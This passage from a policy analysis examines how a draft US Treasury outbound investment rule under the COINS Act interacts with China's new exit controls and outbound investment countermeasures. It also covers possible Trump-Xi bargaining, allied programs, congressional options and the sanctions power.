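New exit rules also let Chinese officials stop engineers and founders from leaving the country if their expertise bears on "industrial and technological security", according to Prior's *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (2026). Senior AI staff at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek need approval before going abroad, and Bloomberg reported in September that the requirement now extends to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives.

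These exit rules may do more than Treasury's new control test to prevent another case like Manus, because a founder who can't leave the country will find it hard to move a startup abroad.

### When both governments regulate the same deal

The table shows how the two systems would overlap if Treasury adopted its draft and Beijing adopted its export list. The deals are invented.

| Deal | Washington | Beijing |
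|---|---|---|
| An American fund buys a stake in an unlisted AI lab in Beijing | Banned | The lab may need approval to take the money |
| The lab's Chinese founders move it to Singapore, then sell the fund a stake | Banned if the founders still direct the company | Possible security review of the move, and a licence for any restricted technology |
| An American drugmaker licenses a gene therapy from a Shanghai laboratory | Outside the rule | May need an export licence |
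| Treasury makes the fund sell its Singapore stake, and a Shanghai company wants to buy it | Sale required | The purchase is a Chinese outbound investment, so officials may review it |

The drug licence matters most to American business because licensing is the main route the draft leaves open to drugmakers. Treasury's decision to leave it open would achieve little if Beijing refused the export. But Chinese drugmakers earn a lot from these deals, so Beijing has a reason to approve most of them.

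In the first three rows, an investor can obey both governments by walking away, but doing so may expose it to Chinese countermeasures, such as trade restrictions and bans on investing in China. The Chinese regulation allows these against a foreign organisation that breaks off ordinary dealings with Chinese investors or discriminates against their investments overseas. Freshfields' *PRC's first overarching outbound investment regulation* interprets this as covering organisations that merely comply with another government's discriminatory policy.

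Suppose an American industrial company has promised a second payment to the Singapore startup but cancels it because the final rule forbids it. The founders could complain to Beijing that the company has interrupted an ordinary deal. Paying would risk a Treasury fine of up to twice the value of the deal, while cancelling could lose the company its Chinese customers. A small venture fund with no business in China has much less to fear from such a complaint.

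The countermeasures are less suited to cases where an American declines to invest in a startup that operates only inside China, because the regulation protects Chinese investors and their assets abroad. Beijing has other laws for those cases, including one against foreign sanctions. No one knows how often it will use any of them against companies that are only following American law.

The conflict can also complicate the investor's filing with Treasury. The regulation restates that Chinese companies must follow Chinese law when they give evidence and other materials to foreign bodies. A target that has promised an ownership chart for a Treasury notice may therefore want a Chinese lawyer to review it first, but the investor has only 30 days after closing to file the notice.

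### Could a trade bargain soften the rule?

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year. The account of the talks in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), which draws on the Chinese readout, doesn't mention the investment proposal. The two sides promised more cooperation on AI and drug control. They had also discussed a framework for investment, modelled on a new board that handles tariff cuts, but progress has been slow. The proposal may still have come up in private, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department wrote it, attended the talks.

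The talks settled little else. China Briefing reported no tariff changes, and EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported that a three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin produced no agreement on advanced technology. The next chances for a deal are this month, when Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, and 10 January, when their trade truce runs out. Both dates fall after comments on the draft close and before Treasury has to issue the final rule.

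Rhodium Group's analysts think the stakes of technology competition put "hard limits" on what Trump will trade away. The timing of two recent actions supports this view. Treasury published the draft during the truce, about a month after Xi had visited Washington, and the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules days before the Shenzhen meeting. Trump could have delayed both if he had wanted to keep technology out of the talks.

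The administration has traded technology controls before. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) recounts that both countries suspended some export controls under the 2025 truce. Commerce suspended for a year an American rule that extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one. Treasury's draft uses a similar idea when it checks a target's affiliates. *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump’s China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (IANS, 2026) describes an administration divided over how far to restrict China's access to technology, so the draft may not reflect a settled position.

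Beijing could offer to extend its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in return for concessions on the rule. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers need all three, and the suspension was due to end in late November.

Trump can't bargain away the notice requirement, because the COINS Act makes it mandatory. But he could have Treasury move AI or biotechnology from the ban to the notice tier, narrow the affiliate check, or give investors a long time to adjust. Treasury could also exempt particular deals or enforce the rule leniently. Changes to the rule's text would look like an ordinary response to public comments, so outsiders might never learn that they were part of a bargain.

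A large US concession on AI investment still seems unlikely, mainly because Beijing has little reason to bargain for one. It has told its leading labs to refuse American capital, and their main shortage is of chips. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". If Xi can ask for only a limited number of favours, he will probably focus on those controls.

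Biotechnology is a more plausible candidate. American drugmakers want drugs from Chinese developers, who want American partners, and the law doesn't require Treasury to cover the sector.

### What allied governments have adopted

The COINS Act directs the executive branch to coordinate with other countries and encourage them to set up similar programs, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most of those countries are still far from having comparable programs.

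- **European Union.** In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that member states review their companies' investments abroad since 2021 in chips, AI and quantum technology. The recommendation isn't binding, and it asked governments to collect information, not to block deals.
- **United Kingdom.** Britain has no separate outbound program. Ministers can use the National Security and Investment Act 2021 to review some investments abroad, but only if the foreign company or asset has a link to Britain.
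- **Japan.** Investors must notify the government in advance of investments abroad in a short list of sectors, such as weapons manufacturing.
- **Taiwan.** Companies have needed approval to invest in mainland China for decades, and the government keeps the most advanced chip production out of their factories there.

Neither measure above would stop a German or Japanese fund from buying a stake in a Chinese AI lab. Caixin Global's *The Geopolitics of Capital and China's Outbound Investment Overhaul* (2026) groups the EU and Japan with the United States as economies that have introduced controls on capital flows, which is true only in a loose sense.

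Washington can reward allies for doing more. A government that adopted a serious program could ask Treasury for the third-country exemption, which would make it easier for Americans to invest in that country's companies with large Chinese shareholders.

Washington can also apply pressure through trade. Its reciprocal trade deals offer partners better tariff treatment in return for commitments, including some on economic security. Rhodium Group's analysts expect the administration to use the economic security provisions to push partners to match US investment and export controls. The August 2025 US-EU joint statement on trade already promises cooperation on reviewing outbound investment, but that commits the EU to very little, and the Commission can't impose a ban without going through the member states.

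The draft's breadth may make it harder to persuade allies to adopt similar rules. An ally that copied the current rules would have to restrict investment in military AI and very large models, which many European governments could defend to their own companies. An ally that copied the draft's flat ban would also have to stop carmakers from investing in Chinese driving software. In 2022 Volkswagen agreed to put about €2.4 billion into a partnership with Horizon Robotics, a Chinese company that develops such software and the chips that run it. A German government seems very unlikely to ban a similar deal at Washington's request.

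Allied controls would make the most difference in drug development and manufacturing, where American and other foreign companies compete for the same Chinese partners.

### What Congress could change

Treasury must send Congress its first report on the program in June 2027. If Treasury issues the final rule in March 2027, the report will mostly describe how the old rules worked, and lawmakers may have to wait until June 2028 for a full year of evidence on the new ones.

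Democrats will control both chambers from January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told China Money Network that the party is signalling a push for strict export controls on high-end AI chips. That push does not directly concern investment, but the COINS Act had support from both parties, and the House committee on competition with China was one of its main backers. If Treasury softened the final rule soon after a trade deal, the new committee chairs could call Bessent to explain why.

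Passing a law would be harder. Trump could veto a bill to widen the program, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Pending bills also lapse when the new Congress convenes in January, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The obvious way to avoid both problems is to add the measure to the annual defence bill, as Congress did with the COINS Act, because presidents rarely veto that bill.

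Congress can influence the program without adding new restrictions. It could appropriate more of the money it authorised, which would let Treasury hire more staff. It could also press Treasury to use its existing powers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the act allows Treasury to set up a public database of covered foreign companies. This would save investors a lot of checking, though a company missing from the database could still be covered. The act also lets Treasury, after consulting Congress and the public, add other kinds of transaction that contribute to a country of concern's military or surveillance capabilities. Treasury could in principle use this power to cover some technology licences.

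### The sanctions power

The COINS Act's separate sanctions power could have a larger effect than any of these changes because it can cover publicly traded shares. Once the president names a company, Americans cannot buy significant amounts of its shares or debt.

For example, an American fund can now buy new shares in a Hong Kong-listed AI company that sells surveillance software to the police, but it couldn't if the president had sanctioned the company. The president presumably couldn't sanction a listed company that only makes software for accountants, because the power is limited to companies with significant defence or surveillance operations.

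The sanctions power is therefore a better answer to the worry about public markets than extending the outbound rule to every listed company with some AI. It targets the companies that concern Congress most, and index funds only have to check a list. But officials have to investigate companies one at a time, and a company can reorganise or change its name.

The president also doesn't have to impose sanctions. The act requires an annual assessment of Chinese companies on other agencies' lists, so Congress will at least be able to see which ones he hasn't sanctioned. But he has no deadline for acting, so sanctions would be easier to hold back during trade talks than the investment rule.

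### Public comments on the draft

The comment period closes on Monday, 7 December. Trade associations and law firms often file on the last day, so the record is still too incomplete to show how industries are divided over the draft. Comments can change a rule, and they led to the current carve-out for fine-tuning.

Companies with business in China have reason to be careful about the comments they file. The Chinese regulation allows Beijing to put organisations and individuals on a countermeasures list if they took part, even indirectly, in formulating measures it considers discriminatory. A comment asking for a narrower biotechnology ban is unlikely to cause trouble, but one asking Treasury to extend the rule to a Chinese competitor might. If companies that favour stricter rules keep quiet, the public record will make industry look more opposed to the draft than it is.
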